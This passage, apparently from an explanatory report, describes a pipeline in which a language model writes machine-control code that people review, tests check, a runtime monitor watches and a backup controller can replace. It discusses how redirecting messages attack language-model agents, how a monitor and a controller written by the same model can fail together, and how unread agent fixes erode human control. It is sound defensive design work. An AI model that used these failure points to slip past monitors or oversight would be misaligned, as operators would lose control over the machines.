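2. A language model writes the program, using a simulator and no real equipment.
3. People read the program. Software tests it and proves the limits where it can, and a different language model looks for faults.
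4. Engineers install exactly the version that passed. It can't call a language model or change its own code.
5. A monitor compares what happens with what the designers assumed. If the two differ too much, the machine stops or a simple backup takes over.
6. Any repair goes back through step 3.

The last step is easy to neglect, because an operator whose machine has stopped will be tempted to install a coding agent's fix without reading it. If this became a habit, the language model would gradually end up running the machine, with short delays.

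Once a language model has written the policy as code, the model makes no choices at run time. The controller doesn't interpret language, so nobody can redirect it with a cleverly worded message, a common attack on language-model agents. It can't form a new plan, and updates to the model don't change its behavior. The same inputs and stored values lead to the same action, apart from any randomness written into the program, so investigators can replay an accident exactly.

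Inspectable code policies still leave several risks. The task description may be wrong, the real machine may differ from the simulator, and a hidden flaw may survive the checks. If a neural network supplies the list of objects and makes a mistake, even a correct program will act on the wrong list. Inspectable code also does nothing to stop people who want a harmful controller, or to limit what the language model might do in other settings.

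A monitor and a backup can reduce these risks. Ammann describes systems in which a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller are certified together. Suppose the main controller fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000. Together they let through one dangerous failure in a million hours, but only if their faults are independent. If one language model wrote both programs and misinterpreted the same sensor in each, they could fail together nearly every time. A monitor written by a person, or based on a separate sensor, gives more protection than a second program from the same model.

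The evidence supports this arrangement for some kinds of task much better than for others.

| Kind of task | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Control with a few named quantities and a good simulator, such as fluid flow or insulin doses | Code policies matched or beat deep RL in many simulated tests, so careful trials are reasonable |
| Moving objects whose positions are known | Good results when geometry decides the outcome, poor ones for pouring and sweeping |
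| Walking, or handling objects with fingers | A trained network for the movement, with simple limits in code around it |
| Acting on camera images | A trained network for vision and code for the decisions, with separate checks on the vision |
| Open-ended work with documents, software or people | No code policy, only coded restrictions on a language-model agent |

Nearly all the favourable results come from simulators, which suits the second step of the arrangement but provides little evidence about the fifth. The third step is the least tested. Researchers have measured how well hundreds of these programs perform, but there seems to be no experiment in which people read a program written by a language model, approved or rejected it, and then found out whether they were right.
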